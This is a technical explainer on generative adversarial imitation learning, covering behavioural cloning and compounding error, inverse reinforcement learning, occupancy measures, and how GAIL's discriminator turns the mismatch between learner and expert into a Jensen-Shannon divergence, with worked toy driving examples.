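# Generative adversarial imitation learning and its risk-sensitive extension

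## Learning to act from demonstrations

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a driving program, from recordings of an expert performing the task. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* to copy behaviour without first working out what the expert was trying to achieve. Training adjusts the agent until a classifier can hardly tell its situations and actions from the expert's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) that such adversarial methods remain a dominant approach to imitation. However, GAIL compares averages, so an agent can match the expert's mean performance and still fail badly more often than the expert does. Risk-sensitive extensions change the objective to account for the worst runs as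 well as the average.

### States, actions and costs

The *state* s is the situation at one moment. In driving, for example, it includes the car's position in its lane, its speed, and the traffic around it. The *action* a is what the driver does next with the wheel and pedals. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to end, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on.

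A *cost* c(s,a) is a number attached to each state and action, and the aim is to keep it low. Mid-lane driving might cost 0, brushing the kerb 1 and a collision 100. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. The *total cost* of a trajectory τ adds these numbers up, with later ones discounted:

C(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 counts in full now but as about 0.35 ten steps from now. The total cost varies from run to run because the traffic varies and the policy may be random. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a low expected total cost.

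That search needs a cost function, which somebody has to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, how often to change lanes, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both could drive competently, neither believed they could confidently state the weights for these factors, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

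Ho and Ermon work with a strict version of the problem. The learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories and can run its own policy in the environment, often a simulator, and observe the results. It receives no cost signal and cannot ask the expert what to do in a state missing from those trajectories.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest approach is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning on the recorded state-action pairs to predict the expert's action a from the state s. Training usually picks the policy π that minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs. It needs no trial runs.

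Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) described ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a modified van by imitating a human driver. It passed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels through five hidden units to 30 steering directions. After training on about five minutes of a person's driving, it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour. But a person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. To supply them, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and recomputed the steering direction for each shifted view. Road geometry makes that recomputation possible, but many tasks have no comparable structure to use.

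Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much worse the clone can do than the expert. Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the clone's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each. The other arises because a mistake can take the clone to states the expert never visited, where its training gives no guidance, and it may then incur the full cost on every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a classifier would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 independent examples, while the bound on the clone's extra cost is 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction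 to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing examples. It runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can easily recover from a mistake, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions during training, which Ho and Ermon's setting does not allow.

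How badly errors compound depends on the conditions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate, even if it can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that the error of cloning with the logarithmic loss given above grows only linearly with the length of the run if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same rule at every time step, and the class of policies it considers contains the expert's. If the range of the total reward is also fixed, the error no longer depends on the length. The quadratic rate returns when the policy has a separate rule for each step. In their experiments on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the cloned policies worse.

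Those assumptions can fail. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) show that error depends strongly on run length, and suggest that the main cause is a policy class that cannot represent the expert, more than a shortage of data. The worst case is worse in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error there can double with each step, and that committing to several actions at once reduces the growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove exponential compounding in such settings. The simulated walker is also a continuous control task, so this worst case does not describe every robot. Cloning remains in wide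 use, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, credits recorded human demonstrations with solving tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. It also gives nearly the same warning as Pomerleau, that training covers the states in the demonstrations and a low prediction error there does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

### Inferring the cost first

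*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the other end. It looks for a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that cost. Abbeel and Ng assume that the unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as "just hit another car" or "in the middle lane". Their algorithm, restated in terms of costs, runs as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
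2. Find the feature weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, solve the full reinforcement learning problem for the cost with these weights, add the resulting policy to the list and return to step 2.

The learner acts in the environment during training, so it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, say this is why methods that train this way do not suffer from compounding errors. Ho and Ermon explain the absence of compounding errors by the cost function, which ranks whole trajectories, whereas behavioral cloning fits single decisions.

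Step 4 requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, which is harder than the imitation problem it is meant to serve. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds stays manageable, but Swamy and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of interactions with the environment grows at least as fast as |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of available actions and T is the number of steps. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million. Restarting the learner from states in the expert's recordings reduces this to a polynomial, but in the worst case errors then compound quadratically again. According to Chen and colleagues, the loop between cost and policy is still the main bottleneck in 2026. Their method avoids the loop and trains two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most of their tests.

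Learning a cost function first is also somewhat wasteful. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that many different cost functions can explain the same behaviour. A cost function also does not by itself tell the learner how to act. Ho and Ermon asked why the learner should have to recover a cost at all if the goal is to act like the expert.

### Counting visits

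Their answer rests on a quantity that describes behaviour without mentioning cost. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted expected number of visits it makes to each pair of state and action:

d_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

A toy driving example shows how to compute it. The car is either in the centre of the lane or at the edge. The driver either steers, which puts the car in the centre at the next step, or glances away, which puts it at the edge. In both states the driver steers with probability 0.75. The trip starts in the centre, and γ = 0.8.

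From the second step on, the car is in the centre with probability 0.75 and at the edge with probability 0.25. The discount weights of those steps, 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ..., sum to 4. The centre therefore has 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4 discounted visits, including the start, and the edge has 0.25 × 4 = 1. The car steers on three quarters of the discounted visits to each position. The costs in the table are arbitrary.

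| State and action | Visits d | Cost c | d × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, steer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre, glance away | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge, steer | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Edge, glance away | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 5 | | 4 |

The expected total cost of this driver is 4, the sum of the last column. Working through time gives the same figure. The first step costs 0.25 on average and each later step 0.9375, so the total is 0.25 + 4 × 0.9375 = 4. The two methods agree for any policy and any cost, because they add up the same terms in a different order:

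E[C(τ)] = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s | π) π(a|s) c(s,a) = Σₛ,ₐ d_π(s,a) c(s,a)

The visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 here. Some authors, including Burnwal and colleagues, multiply the visits by 1 − γ to make the occupancy measure a probability distribution. The four entries are then 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05.

The visits column depends only on the driver and the road. If a learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the two have the same expected total cost under every possible cost function, including the one nobody could specify. If the match is approximate, their expected costs differ by at most the largest absolute cost times the sum of the absolute differences in visits. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. For example, dividing the 3 visits for steering in the centre by the 4 visits to the centre gives the probability of steering there, 0.75. Matching visits is therefore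 a sound target for imitation, and Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning implicitly optimizes for it.

### Training against a classifier

In the toy example, a learner could count pairs of state and action. In a large environment, a finite set of recordings misses nearly every pair, and a learner that matched the raw counts would have to avoid every pair missing from the recordings. GAIL therefore uses a comparison that works from samples, adapted from generative adversarial networks.

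*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes a game between two neural networks. A generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as images. A discriminator D receives artificial and real samples and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Under the convention used for GAIL, this number is high for artificial samples (the 2014 paper uses the opposite convention). Training alternates between updating the discriminator to classify better and updating the generator to lower the discriminator's output on artificial samples. In the ideal version of the game, training converges to a point where the artificial samples have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This guarantee relies on convexity, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, and does not carry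 over to practice because updates to the parameters of deep networks lack that property.

In GAIL the learner's visits take the place of the artificial samples, and the expert's visits take the place of the real ones. This leaves open how to turn the game into a training procedure that copies an expert without a reward, and what such copying misses about rare bad outcomes. An average total cost of 4 can come from ten runs with a cost of 4 each, or from nine runs at 2 and a tenth at 22. Matching visits fixes the average in both cases, but the average does not show whether there was a run at 22, which would matter to a passenger if the runs were car trips.

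## How inverse reinforcement learning reduces to matching occupancy measures

GAIL grew out of an analysis of the two-stage method it replaces, which infers a cost function from the expert's behaviour and then solves the reinforcement learning problem for that cost function. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy would result if both stages were solved exactly. That policy minimises a penalty on the difference between how often the learner and the expert visit each state and action, plus a term that favours randomness. This objective contains no cost function, so a learner can minimise it directly.

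### Entropy as a tie-breaker

Inferring a cost has a trivial solution. If every state and action costs zero, every policy is optimal, so zero cost "explains" any behaviour at all. An entropy term removes the ambiguity, as Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain. *Causal entropy* measures how random a policy's actions are, given the states it meets:

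H(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

A step adds no entropy if the policy always takes the same action in that state, and the most if all actions are equally likely. The toy driver who steers with probability 0.75 has an entropy of 0.56 per step (in natural logarithms), or 2.81 over the 5 discounted steps of a trip. A driver who chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step reaches 3.47, the maximum for two actions.

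Reinforcement learning with this term minimises the expected cost minus a credit for entropy:

RL(c) = argmin_π [ d_π·c − βH(π) ]

Here d_π·c means Σₛ,ₐ d_π(s,a) c(s,a), the expected total cost, and "argmin" means the policy that minimizes the expression. The number β > 0 is the weight on entropy. Ho and Ermon set it to 1 in this derivation, but the argument works for any positive value. Under zero cost, the coin-tosser is now the only optimal driver. Under other costs, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−Q(s,a)/β), where Q(s,a) is the expected cost of taking that action and continuing optimally, minus the entropy credit for later steps, so high-cost actions are rare but never impossible. According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this suits human demonstrators because the model can treat their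 lapses as random mistakes.

Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the policy's own choices. The ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

### The inverse problem

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with a cost regulariser ψ, solves

IRL(π_E) = argmax_c [ −ψ(c) + min_π ( d_π·c − βH(π) ) − d_E·c ]

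where π_E is the expert's policy and d_E its occupancy measure. Leave ψ aside for a moment. The inner minimum is the best score any policy can achieve under the cost c. The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so this minimum is at most d_E·c − βH(π_E). After subtracting d_E·c, the whole expression is therefore at most −βH(π_E), and it reaches that ceiling exactly when the expert is optimal for c. The outer maximisation thus searches for costs that make the expert optimal. If the allowed costs include none, it finds one under which the expert falls short by as little as possible, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out.

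Ho and Ermon allow any cost function, so each pair of state and action can have its own cost. This avoids hand-picked features, but it also makes the method easily overfit a finite set of recordings. The regulariser ψ counters this by penalising some cost functions more than others, and it can rule out a cost function by giving it an infinite penalty. ψ has to be convex, which means that its value at the average of two cost functions is never above the average of its values at the two. This requirement is mild because ψ only has to be convex in the costs themselves, not in the parameters of a neural network that computes them.

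### Which visit counts are possible

The expected cost d_π·c is linear in the visits, which makes it attractive to optimise over occupancy measures instead of policies. But not every table of visits belongs to a possible driver. A valid occupancy measure has no negative entries, and for every state s it satisfies

Σₐ d(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and s′ and a′ run over the possible previous states and actions. The left side is the number of discounted visits to s. The right side adds up the ways to get there, by starting in s or by arriving from somewhere else one step later, hence the factor γ. These equations are the *Bellman flow constraints*.

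In the toy example, steering leads to the centre and glancing away leads to the edge. In the centre, the expert has 3 visits with steering and 1 with glancing away. At the edge, the expert has 0.75 with steering and 0.25 with glancing away. The centre has 4 visits in total, and the right side of the constraint gives 1 + 0.8 × (3 + 0.75) = 4. The edge has 1 visit in total, and the right side gives 0.8 × (1 + 0.25) = 1. Suppose the table instead had the driver steering on all 4 visits to the centre and on the 1 visit to the edge. The right side for the edge would be 0, because a driver who always steers never reaches the edge, but the table would still have 1 visit there, so the constraint would fail.

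Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that the constraints are sufficient as well as necessary. Ho and Ermon restate the result as their Proposition 3.1: if d satisfies the flow constraints, it is the occupancy measure of the policy

π_d(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′)

and of no other *stationary* policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every time step. To see why, take any d that satisfies the constraints, compute π_d by this division, and multiply the constraint for each state s by π_d(a|s):

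d(s,a) = π_d(a|s) [ p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) ]

This is one linear equation for each entry of d. The true occupancy measure of π_d satisfies the same equations, because every visit to a pair happens either at the start or one step after another visit. It remains to show that the equations have only one solution. If there were two, the sum of the absolute differences between them would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that sum must be zero. The division is 0/0 in a state with no visits, so d does not determine the policy there, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that any action probabilities will do.

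Because the constraints are linear, the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, so the valid measures form a convex set. A driver who always steers has visits of 5, 0, 0 and 0, in the same order as above, and one who always glances away has 0, 1, 0 and 4. Their average, 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 2, is the occupancy measure of a driver who steers five times out of six in the centre and never at the edge. Syed and colleagues use this property to replace any *mixed policy*, which picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout, with a stationary policy that has the same expected total cost. The total cost can still vary differently from run to run under the two policies. With the costs of the earlier table (0, 1, 2 and 6), tossing a coin to choose between the first two drivers gives a total cost of 0 on half of the trips and 25 on the other half.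 The stationary driver has the same average, 12.5, but reaches 25 on only one trip in six.

Entropy translates into visits as well:

H̄(d) = −Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) log [ d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′) ]

Ho and Ermon prove that this function is *strictly concave*, which means the entropy of an average of two different occupancy measures is higher than the average of their entropies. For example, the two extreme drivers both have entropy 0, while their stationary average has entropy 1.35. The proof uses a standard inequality for sums of logarithms, whose two sides are equal only if both measures yield the same policy. By Proposition 3.1, measures that yield the same policy are identical.

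Reinforcement learning is generally not a convex problem in the policy, but in terms of occupancy measures it becomes the minimisation of a convex function over a convex set. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses occupancy measures for their linearity and flexibility. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses a similar one-to-one map to obtain a convex problem for very large populations of interacting agents.

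### From a penalty on costs to a penalty on mismatch

The last tool is the *convex conjugate* of a function f:

f*(x) = max_y [ x·y − f(y) ]

Strictly, this is a supremum, since the maximum may be infinite or only approached. As an example, consider a single cost c with the regulariser ψ(c) = c²/2, and a learner that makes x = 0.5 more visits than the expert. The expression 0.5c − c²/2 then peaks at 0.125, when c = 0.5. For general x, the peak is at c = x and the conjugate is x²/2.

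Here c acts as a price per visit, so x·c is the extra amount the learner pays compared with the expert. The conjugate is the largest extra amount that any choice of prices can produce, after deducting the penalty ψ for extreme prices. Comparing the coin-tossing driver with the expert gives a difference for each of the four pairs:

| State and action | Coin-tosser's visits | Expert's visits | Difference x |
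|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, steer | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Centre, glance away | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edge, steer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Edge, glance away | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

How bad this mismatch is depends on the regulariser:

| Regulariser ψ(c) | Conjugate ψ*(x) | Value for the coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squared costs | Half the sum of squared differences | 1.56 |
| 0 if all costs lie between −1 and 1, otherwise infinite | Sum of absolute differences | 3 |
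| 0 for every cost function | 0 if all differences are 0, otherwise infinite | Infinite |

Tight limits on the costs give a mild penalty on mismatch, and no limits give an infinitely harsh one.

### Proposition 3.2 and its proof

The central result is that the two-stage method returns the policy

RL(IRL(π_E)) = argmin_π [ ψ*(d_π − d_E) − βH(π) ]

Inferring a cost and then optimising it therefore amounts to bringing the learner's visits close to the expert's, with the conjugate of the regulariser as the measure of closeness. The proof puts both sides of the equation into a single function of an occupancy measure and a cost function:

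L(d,c) = −βH̄(d) + (d − d_E)·c − ψ(c)

Inverse reinforcement learning picks a cost c̃ that maximises, over c, the minimum of L over d. Reinforcement learning then picks the measure d̃ that minimises L(d,c̃), because the terms ψ(c̃) and d_E·c̃ do not depend on d. The right side of the proposition reverses the order and picks a measure d* that minimises, over d, the maximum of L over c. This is because, for each d, the conjugate ψ*(d − d_E) is the maximum over c of (d − d_E)·c − ψ(c). The task is to show that d̃ = d*.

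For an arbitrary function, the order of the minimum and the maximum matters, since whoever chooses second can respond to the first choice. The minimax theorem guarantees that both orders give the same value under certain conditions, and the preparations above supply them. L is convex in d because entropy is concave and the middle term is linear. It is concave in c because ψ is convex. The valid occupancy measures form a convex set by the flow constraints, and the set is bounded because the visits always sum to 1/(1 − γ). It follows that

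min_d L(d,c̃) = max_c min_d L(d,c) = min_d max_c L(d,c) = max_c L(d\*,c) ≥ L(d\*,c̃) ≥ min_d L(d,c̃)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so both inequalities are equalities. The pair (d\*,c̃) is therefore a *saddle point*, meaning that d\* minimises L(d,c̃) over occupancy measures d and c̃ maximises L(d\*,c) over cost functions c. By definition, d̃ also minimises L(d,c̃). Because entropy is strictly concave, L(d,c̃) is strictly convex in d and has at most one minimiser on a convex set, so d̃ = d\*. By Proposition 3.1, the two policies are also equal.

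The last step fails without the entropy term. If β = 0 and ψ allows zero cost, the inverse stage may return zero cost, and the reinforcement learning stage may then return any policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any strictly convex penalty on the policy's action probabilities can replace entropy. Such a penalty is also strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so optimizing the learned reward with the penalty recovers only the expert, provided that the expert is optimal for some reward in the allowed class.

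### Exact matching and its prices

If ψ is constant, the mismatch penalty is infinite unless the visits agree everywhere. Corollary 3.2.1 of Ho and Ermon draws the conclusion that the learned policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They prove it directly, starting from a constrained problem:

minimise −βH̄(d) subject to d(s,a) = d_E(s,a) for every s and a

Only one measure satisfies the constraints, but stating the task as an optimisation problem is useful because of how such problems are usually solved. The standard method replaces each constraint with a term in the objective, which is the amount of violation multiplied by a weight called a *Lagrange multiplier* or dual variable. Multiplying each difference d(s,a) − d_E(s,a) by a weight c(s,a) and adding the results to the objective gives the function L again, apart from the constant ψ, so the multipliers are the costs. Inverse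 reinforcement learning is therefore the dual of matching occupancy measures, and it finds a cost function under which a learner free to behave in any way would choose to behave like the expert.

For the toy expert, one such set is easy to write down: c(s,a) = −β log π_E(a|s). With β = 1, steering costs 0.29 and glancing away costs 1.39, wherever the car is. Under this cost, the learner's objective becomes

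d_π·c − βH(π) = β E[Σₜ γᵗ log ( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_E(aₜ|sₜ) )]

where the learner's policy π generates the run. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the learner agrees with the expert in every state it visits. These prices bear no resemblance to the costs in the earlier table, and other prices would serve equally well. The formula also exposes a limit of the corollary. If the expert never takes some action in a state it visits, the logarithm is infinite, and no finite cost makes the expert optimal, because the entropy credit always leaves some probability for every action. The corollary assumes that the inverse problem has a solution, which in this case it does not.

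Ho and Ermon interpret the slow loop between cost and policy in older methods as a form of *dual ascent*. Gleave and Toyer describe it as alternating between finding the best policy for the current costs and adjusting the costs by a small step. In the toy problem, the best policy at zero cost is the coin-tosser. Its visits differ from the expert's by −1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, so a step of size 0.1 sets the costs to −0.15, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.075. The cost rises for actions that the learner overuses and falls for steering in the centre, which it underuses. The cycle repeats until the visits match.

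Exact matching has further problems when d_E is estimated from a finite set of recordings. It keeps the learner away from every state-action pair the recordings miss, and its constraints are often impossible to satisfy. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and three recordings begin with it. They cannot split evenly between the two states, so the recorded visits violate the flow constraints unless later visits happen to make up the difference. When the flow constraints are violated, every policy has an infinite penalty, so the learner cannot use the penalty to tell which policies match more closely. There is also one matching constraint for every state-action pair, far too many for a policy with a limited number of parameters. Ho and Ermon therefore keep the formula of Proposition 3.2 but look for a regulariser whose conjugate grows smoothly with the mismatch.

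### Costs built from features

One way to soften the penalty is to restrict the costs, and this recovers methods that are older than GAIL. Let ψ be 0 for cost functions in an allowed set 𝒞 and infinite for all others. The conjugate is then the learner's largest extra cost under any allowed cost function:

ψ*(d_π − d_E) = max over c in 𝒞 of (d_π·c − d_E·c)

Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums of k features, c = w₁f₁ + ... + w_k f_k, form one such set. The learner's expected cost then depends only on its *feature expectations* μᵢ(π) = d_π·fᵢ, the expected discounted total of each feature. If the squares of the weights may sum to at most 1, the worst weights point in the direction of the gap between learner and expert, and the penalty is the length of that gap:

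ψ*(d_π − d_E) = √( Σᵢ (μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E))² )

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is designed to make this distance small. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) explains that other norms follow the same pattern, each corresponding to its own limit on the size of the costs. If the weights have no limit, the penalty becomes a hard constraint again, but with only k multipliers instead of one for every pair. Gleave and Toyer use this form to derive maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which selects the most random policy among those that match the expert's feature expectations.

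Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, make a different choice. Their weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the penalty is the learner's excess on its worst feature:

ψ*(d_π − d_E) = maxᵢ (μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E))

They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. The weights are costs and cannot be negative, which encodes the prior knowledge that more of each feature is bad. This knowledge can let the learner beat the expert. In the toy example, the expert's feature expectations are 1 for being at the edge and 1.25 for glancing away. A driver who always steers has 0 for both, which is better under every allowed weighting, and the method returns that driver if entropy has no weight. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee keeps the learner from doing much better or much worse than the expert, so a poor expert produces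 a poor learner. Improving on the expert is desirable if the goal is good driving, but not if it is a faithful model of how a particular person drives.

In small environments these problems are quick to solve. The number of rounds grows with log k in Syed and Schapire's algorithm, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's, but each round still requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds with a single linear program, which can find the best occupancy measure because the flow constraints and the feature expectations are both linear in d. Dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the total visits to that state then gives the policy. On a grid of 24 by 24 cells with 576 features, this took 1.86 seconds, compared with 75.81 seconds for the fastest version of the older algorithm. However, the program needs the transition probabilities and a variable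 for every state-action pair.

For larger problems, Ho and Ermon cite an earlier algorithm by Ho, Gupta and Ermon. It finds the worst allowed cost function for the current policy, takes one small step to improve the policy under that cost function, and repeats, without ever solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm trained neural network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions.

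Features also reduce the amount of data a learner needs, because it has to estimate only k averages from the recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for features of size at most 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If the expert is optimal for some cost of this kind, then (32/ε²) log(2k/δ) sufficiently long trajectories are enough to come within ε of the expert's score per discounted step, including entropy, with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,000 trajectories with 10 features and about 34,000 with 1,000. These worst-case figures are large, but they less than double when the number of features increases a hundredfold.

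The approach can fail when the expert is not optimal for any allowed cost. Suppose that the only feature is being at the edge of the lane. The toy expert makes 1 discounted visit there. So does another driver, who steers 15 times out of 16 in the centre but never steers back from the edge. This driver's visits are 3.75, 0.25, 0 and 1. Under the costs in the earlier table, the expected total cost is 4 for the expert and 6.25 for the other driver. Yet their feature expectations are identical, so the mismatch penalty is the same for both, and the choice between them depends on the entropy term. For β below about 0.7, the result is always the driver who steers with probability 0.75 in both positions, even if the recordings came from the one who never steers back. This happens because a cost based on position alone, combined with the entropy credit, produces the same steering probability in both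 positions.

Ho and Ermon describe the general problem in similar terms. Apprenticeship learning encodes the expert's behaviour as a cost function in 𝒞, and if no function in 𝒞 explains that behaviour well, the learned policy will not resemble it. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by a small amount in each state, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest such difference. This limits the loss only when the features are nearly adequate, and it does not guarantee that the learner behaves like the expert.

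Adding features narrows the gap. At the extreme, Syed and colleagues consider one feature for every state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, so matching them means matching how often each pair is visited. But the targets are again recorded counts, most of which are zero. Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that permits nearly any cost function and still gives a usable penalty on sampled data. They found one whose conjugate is the best score a classifier can achieve at distinguishing the learner's visits from the expert's.

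## How GAIL measures the mismatch and trains the policy

Ho and Ermon penalise a cost function according to the costs it gives to the expert's own behaviour. Their regulariser is

ψ(c) = Σₛ,ₐ d_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), where g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ)

provided that every cost is negative. Otherwise ψ(c) is infinite. Requiring negative costs rules out little. In runs that never end, subtracting a constant from every cost lowers all policies' expected totals by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

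The function g has its lowest value, 1.39, at a cost of −0.69. It rises to 2.45 at −0.1 and 4.62 at −0.01, and it grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. It grows slowly as the cost becomes more negative, reaching 5.01 at −5. Zero is the upper limit for costs, so a cost near zero marks behaviour as close to the worst possible, and a cost function that assigns such costs to the expert's behaviour incurs a heavy penalty. State-action pairs that the expert never visits add nothing to the penalty, so they can have any negative cost. The penalty is an average over the expert's visits, so it adapts to the recordings, whereas older methods fix their limits on feature weights in advance.

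### The best score of a classifier

Under Proposition 3.2, the learner's penalty for mismatch is the conjugate of ψ, which is the maximum over c of (d_π − d_E)·c − ψ(c). Every pair has its own cost, so the maximum can be found pair by pair. For one pair it is

max over c < 0 of [ d_π c − d_E c − d_E g(c) ] = max over c < 0 of [ d_π c + d_E log(1 − eᶜ) ]

The −x in g is there to cancel the term −d_E c. Now write D = eᶜ. As c runs through the negative numbers, D runs through the numbers between 0 and 1, and summing over all pairs gives

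ψ*(d_π − d_E) = max over D of Σₛ,ₐ [ d_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + d_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ]

We can now treat D(s,a) as a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner. The usual training loss for such a classifier, the *log-loss*, is −log D for a pair from the learner and −log(1 − D) for a pair from the expert. The sum above is the total log-loss with its sign reversed, so the mismatch is large when some classifier can separate the two sets of visits well. The substitution also gives the cost for a given discriminator, c = log D.

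To find the best discriminator, set the derivative of each term with respect to D to zero:

d_π/D − d_E/(1 − D) = 0, so D*(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / (d_π(s,a) + d_E(s,a))

The discriminator's optimal output for a state-action pair is the learner's share of all visits that the learner and the expert make to that pair. The output is one half when they visit equally often, and it approaches 1 when nearly all the visits are the learner's.

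Inserting D* into the sum gives the size of the mismatch. Let m = (d_π + d_E)/2 be the midpoint of the two occupancy measures, and let KL(p,q) = Σ p log(p/q) be the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Then

ψ*(d_π − d_E) = KL(d_π, m) + KL(d_E, m) − 2 log 2/(1 − γ)

The two KL terms together are the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* as Ho and Ermon define it (many texts take half of this sum). The last term is a constant, because each set of visits sums to 1/(1 − γ). GAIL's full objective is therefore

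minimise over π: JS(d_π, d_E) − βH(π)

The divergence is zero only if the policy's visits match the expert's everywhere, which a penalty on a few features could not guarantee. Even an exact match does not determine how the policy behaves in states the expert never reached. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) constructs a game in which the learned policies match the expert's visits exactly, yet one player can gain a great deal by deviating into such a state.

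### An example with one state

In an example with one state and runs of a single step, the visit frequencies are the action probabilities. The expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each.

| Action | Expert | Learner | Optimal D | Cost log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.385 | −0.96 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.714 | −0.34 |

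A discriminator that always outputs one half scores −1.386, and the optimal one scores −1.285. The difference, about 0.10, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first action has the lower cost, so the policy update makes it more likely. Raising its probability to 0.6 lowers the learner's expected cost from −0.65 to −0.71 and the divergence to about 0.05.

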